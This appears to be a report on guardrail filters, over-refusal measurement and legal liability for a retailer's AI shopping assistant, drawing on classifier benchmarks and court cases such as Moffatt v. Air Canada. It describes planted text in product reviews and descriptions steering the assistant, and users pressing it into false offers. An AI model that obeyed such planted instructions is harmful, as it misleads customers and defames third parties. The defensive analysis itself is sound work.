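| A list of forbidden topics | 87.2 | 14.5 | 71.2 |
| A list of permitted tasks, revised once | At least 96.8 | 93.5 | 95.9 |

The forbidden list caught most attacks but missed most off-topic requests, because nobody can list every subject an assistant shouldn't discuss. The hardest cases were sensible requests meant for a different assistant, such as asking the travel assistant to make a bank transfer. Using both lists together raised the share of acceptable messages that were blocked from 3.6% to 8.2% and slightly lowered accuracy.

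This test favours permitted lists, because Pal and colleagues took the correct labels from the same list that the filter used. If the list's author had forgotten a legitimate task, the test would have counted blocking it as correct. Pal and colleagues warn that incomplete lists block too many real customers. They recommend running the filter on live traffic without blocking anything, then adding the legitimate requests it would have stopped to the list. The garden retailer could do this for a month to count how many customers ask how to cook their courgettes.

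A list of permitted topics is better than a list of forbidden ones for keeping an application within scope. A shop also needs a short forbidden list for content that is unacceptable even in an on-topic reply, such as a slur in an answer about lawnmowers.

### Guardrail classifiers that read a policy

Some guardrail classifiers learn a fixed list of harms during training, while others take a policy written by the developer as input. In 2025, OpenAI released a model of the second kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict.

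Long policies make its job harder. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that both versions did much better when they checked one rule at a time instead of a whole policy. A retailer could do the same for its few most important rules, but each rule would need a separate check.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with their own classifier, Iris. They work outside OpenAI, but for a competitor, Reflection. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. Iris scored about 89 out of 100 on both requests and replies, and both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored more than 10 points lower.

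They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items, which changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost matched Iris's F1 on requests, but it now caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for Iris. A reasoning model's scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to remove false positives also removes many true positives. A retailer that needs few false positives should therefore compare classifiers at the false-positive rate it can accept.

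| Classifier | Tested by | What it had to catch | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Outside researchers | A selected set of violations | 85% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Outside researchers | Injections aimed at AI agents | 54% | 10% |
| Iris | Its makers | Harmful requests | 78.6% | 5% |
| Best competitor | Iris's makers | Harmful requests | 66.1% | 5% |
| Iris | Its makers | Harmful replies | 93.2% | 5% |
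| Best competitor | Iris's makers | Harmful replies | 65.7% | 5% |
| COGNIT-Guard | Its makers | Policy violations | 98.4% | 0.4% |

The Llama Guard figures come from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which also explains the drop from 85% to 54%. The classifier was built to detect harmful content, and an instruction to forward an email may contain none. The figures for *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) look far better, but they come from a test with only 238 acceptable messages. One was wrongly flagged, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 2%. A general model without special training wrongly flagged 36% of the same messages. Iris is meant only for English, and its 14 categories are fixed, so a retailer can't add an exception for advice on killing slugs.

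The delay also varies. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) measured about 0.45 seconds and $0.001 per reply for gpt-oss-safeguard on a single graphics processor. At four replies per conversation, checking them all would cost the garden retailer about $400 a month. Uber's filter took a median of 95 milliseconds, and Pal and colleagues rejected models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic because sending the text away took too long. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier that reasons internally took 57 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate than an earlier one that writes out its reasoning, which took 792 milliseconds. The retailer's customers can probably tolerate a half-second delay, so accuracy should matter more than speed.

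### Gating by domain

A domain gate checks whether a message belongs to the application's subject before the assistant answers. In May 2026, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, proposed one that needs only examples of acceptable text, with no list of forbidden topics. It works as follows:

1. Run the acceptable examples through a small language model. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks down the activity in each of the model's layers into features that roughly correspond to concepts.
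2. Keep the ten strongest features in each layer, and count how often each feature follows each feature of the layer before.
3. For a new message, take every pair of active features *i* and *j* in neighbouring layers and average −log *p*(*j* | *i*), where *p*(*j* | *i*) is the estimated probability that *j* follows *i*.
4. Reject or redirect the message if this average, taken over all the layers, is above a threshold.

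A high score means the model processes the message in a way that is unusual for the acceptable examples. Shaheen and Mendelson set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-scope text and measured how much acceptable text the gate also flagged. With newsgroup posts as the acceptable text and film reviews as the out-of-scope text, the gate wrongly flagged 11% of the posts using a model with 2 billion parameters and 7% using one with 9 billion. An existing method, which compares a model before and after extra training on the domain, wrongly flagged less than 1%.

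The new gate separated news topics better than that method, though with the smaller model it still flagged 3% to 51% of acceptable articles, depending on the topic. It failed on a collection of 150 narrow request types, where it flagged 83% of acceptable requests with the smaller model and 48% with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate such specific requests.

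Some of the gate's errors came from overlap between topics. A gate trained on business news accepted technology articles about company earnings, which a person might also call business news. A garden shop's gate would have the same difficulty with courgette recipes. These error rates are too high to use the gate for blocking customers. The shop would also have to run a separate small model, because companies that rent out models don't normally expose the models' internal activity.

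### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 200 of the garden assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations contain forbidden output. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct alarms: 0.90 × 200 = 180
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,800 = 998
- all alarms: 180 + 998 = 1,178
- share that are correct: 180 / 1,178 ≈ 15%

The filter sounds accurate, but about 85% of its alarms are wrong, because there are 499 acceptable conversations for every forbidden one. It also misses 20 forbidden conversations. The false-positive rate has a large effect on the result:

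| False-positive rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,990 | 3% |
| 1% | 998 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 64% |

A limit of 5%, as in the comparison by Ovalle and colleagues, would therefore produce almost 5,000 false alarms a month at this shop. The retailer could have a second classifier check the 1,178 alarms. If it kept 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 262 would remain, of which 162 (62%) would be correct, but 18 real cases would be lost. The second check would help less if both classifiers made the same mistakes.

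The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the problem is. If 3,000 of the conversations are off-topic, a filter with the same error rates raises 2,700 correct alarms and 970 false ones, so the share is 74%.

### Choosing a response for each kind of output

Whether 15% is good enough depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *L* be the cost of letting a forbidden message through, *F* the cost of acting against an acceptable one, and *p* the probability that a flagged message is forbidden. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or:

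*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

**Blocking slurs.** If a slur costs the retailer £200 on average and a wrongly blocked reply costs £2 in lost sales and annoyance, blocking is worthwhile when *p* is above 2 / 202, or about 1%. If the 200 forbidden outputs are slurs, blocking all 1,178 flagged replies costs about £2,000 a month in wrong blocks but prevents £36,000 of harm. The software can have the model generate a new reply or offer a contact form, so the customer still gets some help.

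**Redirecting off-topic requests** requires a less accurate filter than refusing them. An off-topic answer might cost 10p on average, mostly because a few cause embarrassment. If each wrongful refusal costs £2, refusing is justified only if the filter is right 95% of the time when it flags a request. A redirection such as "I can help with plants, tools and orders. Is your question about one of those?" might cost only 10p when it is wrong, because a real customer can answer yes. The filter then needs to be right only half the time, so 74% is enough.

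To check for bias, the retailer can take 400 fertiliser recommendations from its logs each month and count the brands, because a filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect whether the assistant would have recommended a different fertiliser without the planted text. If one brand's share changes by more than about seven percentage points from the previous month, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer can then check whether a price, the season or a product page changed.

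The 15% is an average, and replies just above the threshold are less likely to be forbidden than replies far above it. A classifier's score isn't a probability, as the errors in toxicity scores showed. The retailer should label a few hundred of its own replies at different score levels, calculate the share that is forbidden at each level, and set each threshold where that share reaches the value from the formula.

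Severity can also determine what happens to the user. Goh and colleagues suggest a warning for discriminatory language and an immediate ban for hate speech. The retailer needs to check where the words came from before banning anyone, because the customer who asked about roses didn't write the insult on the page.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal can come from the model or from the filters around it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones from its general willingness to refuse. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each in three levels of clarity. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests refused, *FA* is the share of safe requests refused, and *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, then:

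- ability to tell them apart: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)
- reluctance to refuse: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

With vague prompts, the models averaged 2.36 for *d′* and 0.506 for *c*. With explicit prompts that also said what to do when unsure, *d′* was 2.41, a difference that could be due to chance, but *c* fell to 0.363. The explicit prompts mostly made the models refuse more of both safe and unsafe requests. These averages correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with vague prompts, and 80% and 5.8% with explicit prompts.

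The three leading commercial models each answered only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study, and a human checker agreed with 69% of the automatic labels on a sample of their replies. The method can still help a retailer assess a new prompt. If the prompt raises both kinds of refusal and leaves *d′* unchanged, it has made the assistant more cautious but no better at recognising risk.

An application can also ask a clarifying question instead of answering or refusing. Prompts that encouraged such questions raised their share of replies from 32% to 47%. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that many tests count these questions as refusals. The garden retailer should record them separately, because asking which weedkiller a customer means is often good service.

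Over-refusal affects some customers more than others. A filter that reacts to certain words will more often block people who ask about a poisoned dog, mention a disability when choosing tools, or say they want a plant for a same-sex partner. Dialect is another likely cause, since Perspective flagged African American English too often and Rufus misread questions that left out "is". Shaheen and Mendelson warn that their gate might reject some user groups more than others, but they didn't measure this.

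A filter's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some customers. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.8% of messages from 95% of customers and 5% of messages from the rest. The overall rate is still about 1%, but messages from the smaller group are about six times as likely to be wrongly blocked.

To measure over-refusal, the retailer can do three things:

1. **Read the alarms.** A random sample would need about 9,500 acceptable messages to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 points. Reading all 1,178 alarms takes about 39 hours at two minutes each and finds every wrong block that month.
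2. **Test sensitive subjects.** Testers write acceptable questions about poison, injury, death, religion and identity, and pair each one with a similar question that the assistant should refuse. The pairs show whether the filter reacts to the meaning or only to the subject.
3. **Compare ways of writing.** Testers reuse the 300 rewritten questions from the group-bias test and count those that the filter blocks in only one version. If one group's rate is much higher, the retailer should change the filter before raising its threshold for everyone.

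The logs don't show how many customers no longer ask a question because the assistant refused them last time. If each refusal had a link under it labelled "This was a proper question", some of the other customers who were wrongly refused would report it.

### How filters fail

Filters fail mostly because they check too little of the interaction. A filter that checks each message separately can miss a request spread over several messages, and one that checks only the final reply can't stop a voucher the assistant has already issued. Uber's filters couldn't stop such a voucher either, because they don't inspect the assistant's intermediate actions.

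A guardrail classifier is also a language model, so text written to mislead the assistant may mislead the classifier too. Using a different model for the filter makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Filters also become outdated when the retailer's business changes. If it starts selling kitchenware, a list of permitted topics written for plants and tools will block questions about saucepans.

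The retailer also has to decide what happens when the filter is slow or offline. The assistant can send replies unchecked, which risks showing a customer a slur, or stop replying, which leaves every customer without help. A compromise is to keep giving the fixed answers on returns and delivery, since they don't need a filter, and replace the open chat with a contact form until the filter works again.

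## Responding to an incident and settling who pays

A filter that catches 90% of forbidden output would still let about 20 bad conversations a month reach the garden retailer's customers. Suppose one of those conversations includes a false claim that a rival nursery sells diseased plants, and the retailer learns of it on a Saturday morning from a customer's screenshot.

### What to do, in order

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the whole conversation, the system prompt, every document the assistant fetched, any actions it took, the model's version and settings, and the reply as the customer saw it. A screenshot leaves out most of this, and a product page can change within hours.
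2. **Stop the exposure.** Remove the suspect document from what the assistant can read, or block replies that name the nursery. If neither works quickly, replace the open chat with a contact form.
3. **Find the cause.** It could be the user, planted material, the retailer's own instructions, the model, or a combination.
4. **Tell the people harmed.** Search the logs for every reply that repeats the claim, then contact the nursery and the customers who received it. If customers don't log in, a correction on the website may be the only way to reach them.
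5. **Notify anyone else who needs to know.** The provider should hear about a breach of its usage policy or a fault in its model, and many insurance policies require prompt notice. If the assistant revealed personal data, EU and UK law normally gives the retailer 72 hours to report it to the data protection regulator.
6. **Correct the fault** and settle what the retailer owes.
7. **Retest.** Add the conversation and several variations to the regular tests. Rerun the ordinary questions too, because a filter that now blocks every mention of plant disease will fail customers whose tomatoes have blight.

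The fourth and fifth steps shouldn't wait for the third if finding the cause takes days. The nursery needs a correction whatever the cause.

A company can also lose a lawsuit because it kept poor records. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new law on defective products, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

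### Finding the cause by replaying the conversation

With a full record, the retailer can replay the conversation on a private copy of the application and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the claim stops appearing |
|---|---|
| Ask the last question alone, in a new conversation | The user's earlier messages |
| Replace the fetched documents with clean copies | Planted or mistaken material |
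| Remove one instruction at a time from the system prompt | The retailer's own instructions |
| Use a different model | The model |

Deleting the planted text may stop the claim, and so may switching to a model that doesn't follow it. The retailer can delete the text that afternoon, but changing the model requires a new round of tests.

Because replies vary, each version needs several runs. If the claim appears in 14 of 20 replays with a certain review and in none of 20 without it, the review is almost certainly involved. Rare failures take more runs to trace. If the claim appears in only 5% of replays, the retailer would need about 60 runs without the claim before concluding that a change had stopped it (the calculation is the same as for toxic replies).

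### When blaming the user is fair

"A user provoked it" fairly explains the insult in the prankster's conversation, because replaying that conversation without his earlier messages would produce a polite answer, but the same explanation would be false for the customer who asked about roses.

In cases between these, the phrase often explains who started the conversation but not why the application went along with it. A retailer that puts an assistant on a public website should expect some customers to swear at it. If one rude message is enough to produce a slur, the retailer can't reasonably blame only the user. The retailer's own instructions to the assistant may also be at fault. xAI acknowledged that its instructions were partly to blame for Grok's antisemitic posts, a few days after Musk had blamed users.

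The excuse is also weaker if the retailer has already seen the same trick work and hasn't fixed it, because it knew another user could do the same. The retailer should finish the replays before publicly blaming anyone, since a customer with a complete log can disprove a hasty statement.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

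Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five required elements: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this reliance caused a loss.

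Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never submitted them, so the decision leaves open whether well-drafted terms could have protected it.

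Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. (Two of the sums in the decision are each wrong by $10. Correct addition of the same figures gives damages of $670.88.)

The chatbot made an ordinary error in answer to an honest question, and no prompt injection was involved. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have used a language model. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning fits the garden assistant's invented promise to refund opened compost within ninety days, because the customer asked the shop about its own policy and got a plausible answer.

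### Would a promise obtained by trickery count?

A user who tricks a shop's AI assistant into making an offer probably can't hold the shop to it. Someone who spends an hour pressing the assistant until it offers a £900 mower for £1 knows that the shop doesn't mean it, so the claim would fail the test of reasonable reliance. A claim in contract would face a similar problem, because English law doesn't generally let a buyer enforce an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake.

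Persistence alone isn't trickery, though. A customer might explain three times that she was in hospital when the returns period ended, and the assistant might then agree to make an exception. Shop staff sometimes make such exceptions, so she could reasonably believe the promise. The retailer would need the full conversation to argue otherwise. The size of the promise would matter as much as the number of attempts.

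If someone else planted the false returns policy in a document, the customer who receives it is in much the same position as Moffatt. The customer asked an honest question and had no way to see the planted text. The retailer would probably have to pay the customer and then try to recover the money from whoever planted the false policy. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, using its filters and test records as evidence.

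### Walters v. OpenAI

The rival nursery never used the assistant, so it didn't rely on anything the assistant wrote. Its claim would be for defamation, and the plaintiff lost the first such US case over AI output to reach a judgment on the evidence.

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. At first ChatGPT answered that it couldn't open the link, as the ABA Journal reports, but after further questions it produced a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out:

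- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew that ChatGPT invents things, and established that the accusation was false within about 90 minutes.
- **Fault.** Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and failed to do so.
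- **Damages.** Walters admitted to having suffered no actual loss.

Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a model known to make things up. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. The order gives developers some comfort, but *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns against drawing broad conclusions from such a weak case. It also points out that judging care by industry practice favours OpenAI, which largely sets that practice, over smaller companies that can't match its spending.

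The nursery would have a better case than Walters. A customer asking a garden shop about plants has no special reason to doubt the answer, and the nursery might be able to show lost sales. Under English law, it would have to prove serious harm to its reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. Tedone thinks that would be hard to prove if only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. It would be easier if the assistant had repeated the claim to 300 customers, or if the screenshot had spread.

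### Later rulings against Google

Two courts in 2026 were less receptive to the defences that had worked for OpenAI.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in the Delaware Superior Court over 22 statements by its AI products, including false accusations of serious crimes (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). On 24 July, the court refused to dismiss the case. It hasn't found Google liable, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could conceivably succeed. The court distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia judge had decided after both sides produced evidence, and did not yet decide what effect Google's disclaimers have.

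Some of Starbuck's evidence consists of "admissions" by the AI, such as that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that manipulative inputs had produced another admission, of a deliberate bias against Starbuck. The court wouldn't assume this without evidence, though it may well be right. A company that argues that a user provoked an output will therefore probably have to prove it.

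The regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from associating a publishing house with subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect contributor to the content of other people's pages (Vetrugno, 2026, *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*). The court held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it connected the publisher to dubious companies, which none of the linked pages did.

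Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse it, and that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable. The order is an interim injunction and doesn't award damages. It isn't final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Connor in Deutsche Welle.

The way Google handled complaints mattered in both cases. The Munich publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. On 24 February it asked for more information. The court noted that Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. In Delaware, Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements, and the judge accepted that ignoring such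 warnings could help to prove actual malice. The garden retailer needs an address where the nursery can send complaints and someone to check it at weekends.

A third case is more like the nursery's. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI answer falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and that a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court. Other disputes have ended without a ruling on liability. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes one against Microsoft that went to arbitration and an earlier suit by Starbuck that settled after four months.

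In *Walters*, *Starbuck* and the Munich case, the defendant built both the model and the product, so none of these rulings settles whether a retailer or its model provider is liable. The Munich court relied partly on the fact that Google offers the AI to users, as a retailer with its own assistant does. But it also relied on Google's control over the algorithms, which a retailer that rents a model doesn't have. The nursery would probably sue the retailer first, because the retailer's name is on the page.

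### California bars one excuse

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California under the state legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which became law on 13 October 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law creates no new right to compensation, so the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The garden retailer could therefore argue that a supplier planted the false claim, or that a user spent an hour prompting the assistant to produce it, but not that the assistant came up with it on its own. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

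The law covers everyone who developed, modified or used the system, so neither the retailer nor the provider can argue that the model caused the harm independently, though each can still blame the other.

### The EU's product liability directive

The EU directive, which allocates responsibility in more detail, explicitly covers software. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025). EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, so a retailer has to check the law of each country where it sells.

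According to Product Law Perspective (2026), an older assistant stays under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings it under the new ones. Changing the model could count as one if it created a new hazard or increased an existing one.

The directive provides compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover the nursery's lost sales, the invented refund, or the £3 that a customer overpays for fertiliser. Nor does it cover an insult, unless the insult causes a medically recognised psychological condition.

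Bad safety advice is a different matter. Suppose the assistant tells a customer in France to mix two cleaning products for her greenhouse, and the fumes injure her. If the assistant counts as a defective product, several rules affect who pays:

- **The retailer** can count as the manufacturer, because that includes a company that has a product made or puts its own name on it.
- **The model provider** can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The customer may claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other.
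- **A third party's actions** don't reduce what the companies owe her, so planted text in a product review would be no defence against her claim.
- **Her own fault** can reduce it or cancel it. A user who had deliberately tricked the assistant into giving the advice might get nothing.
- **A contract** can't limit her claim, so a disclaimer in the retailer's terms wouldn't remove its liability.

The largest uncertainty is whether bad advice makes an assistant defective. The directive's recitals treat software as a product, but not information. The provider could argue that information harmed the customer, as a book might have. She could answer that the software was not as safe as she was entitled to expect. No court has had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

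### A duty tied to what an application can produce

All the rules described so far apply after someone has suffered harm. The EU's ban on "nudification" also imposes a duty before any harm occurs. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It prohibits putting such a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

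A company can break this rule without intending anyone to make such images. Under the provisional agreement in May, as described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a supplier can break it by selling a system for making such images or by selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

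This poses little risk for a text-only garden assistant. But suppose the retailer adds a feature that shows how a bench would look in a photo of the customer's garden, and a customer uploads a picture of a neighbour sunbathing. If the image model can undress the neighbour and nothing in the application prevents it, the retailer can't excuse the result by saying that a user provoked it, because the rule was meant to prevent that misuse. Before launch, the retailer should test whether the feature can alter people at all, and preferably restrict it to adding products from the catalogue.

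It is less clear how strictly authorities will enforce the ban. Enforcement depends on cooperation between national authorities, the European AI Office and the Commission, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Minnesota's own law against nudification took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued to stop it, and a federal court has twice refused to suspend it while the case continues, most recently on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

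### Insurance

A retailer's general liability policy may not cover what its assistant does. Older policies often don't mention AI, which leaves room for a claim, but insurers have begun to exclude it. In 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which usually includes defamation. A narrower version removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which the retailer would need against a claim by the nursery. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability policy.

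In the same year, the start-up Armilla began to offer specialised insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. This kind of policy requires a measurement of the tool's performance when cover begins. If the assistant answered 95% of returns questions correctly at that point and later managed only 85%, the insurer might pay for the resulting losses. It might not pay for a single invented refund, because a 95% success rate already allows for some errors. The scope and accuracy tests would therefore also help the retailer to buy insurance and to claim on it.

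The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers the assistant defaming someone, promising money by mistake, and giving advice that causes injury. The answers may differ, because these losses often fall under separate headings or separate policies.

### How contracts divide the loss

The contract between retailer and provider determines how much of a loss the retailer can pass on, and it usually favours the provider. Standard terms for business customers commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. For a retailer paying £600 a month, the cap would be £7,200. If the nursery won £50,000, the retailer would still bear £42,800, even if the model was entirely to blame.

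Such terms often also require the developer to compensate the provider for claims arising from the developer's product. Providers' promises to compensate developers tend to focus on copyright claims, so they don't help with a false statement about a nursery. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms, but a garden shop will normally have to accept the terms offered or choose another provider.

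These clauses bind only the companies that sign them. If the provider is liable under the EU directive, the injured customer can claim from it directly, whatever liability cap the retailer accepted. The directive lets manufacturers agree not to seek repayment from small software companies, but the largest model providers are too big to qualify.

A shop may have more bargaining power with its suppliers. It can require them to promise that their product descriptions contain no text meant to influence AI systems, and to pay for any losses such text causes. That would give it a clear claim against the supplier behind the hidden fertiliser preference, if the shop had saved the original description.

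### Who would answer for each of the five outputs

The table applies these rules to the five outputs sorted earlier. The prospects differ between countries, and for most of the outputs no court has yet decided a similar case.

| Output | Who is likely to answer | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Slur planted in a product review | The retailer, to the customer. The person who planted it, if anyone can identify them | Unsettled. A single insult often gives no right to compensation, though discrimination or harassment law may apply |
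| Hidden brand preference | The supplier that planted it. The retailer, if it knew or wrote the preference itself | Unsettled. Each customer's loss is too small to sue over, so action by a consumer regulator is more likely |
| Working Python script | The retailer, which pays for the text | Settled in practice, because nobody else has a loss to claim |
| Campaign material under invented names | The user who published it. The retailer may also lose its account with the provider | Fairly clear for the user where election law forbids it, unsettled for the two companies |
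| Invented refund promise | The retailer | Fairly settled for an honest customer, though *Moffatt* binds no other court. Untested where the customer used trickery |
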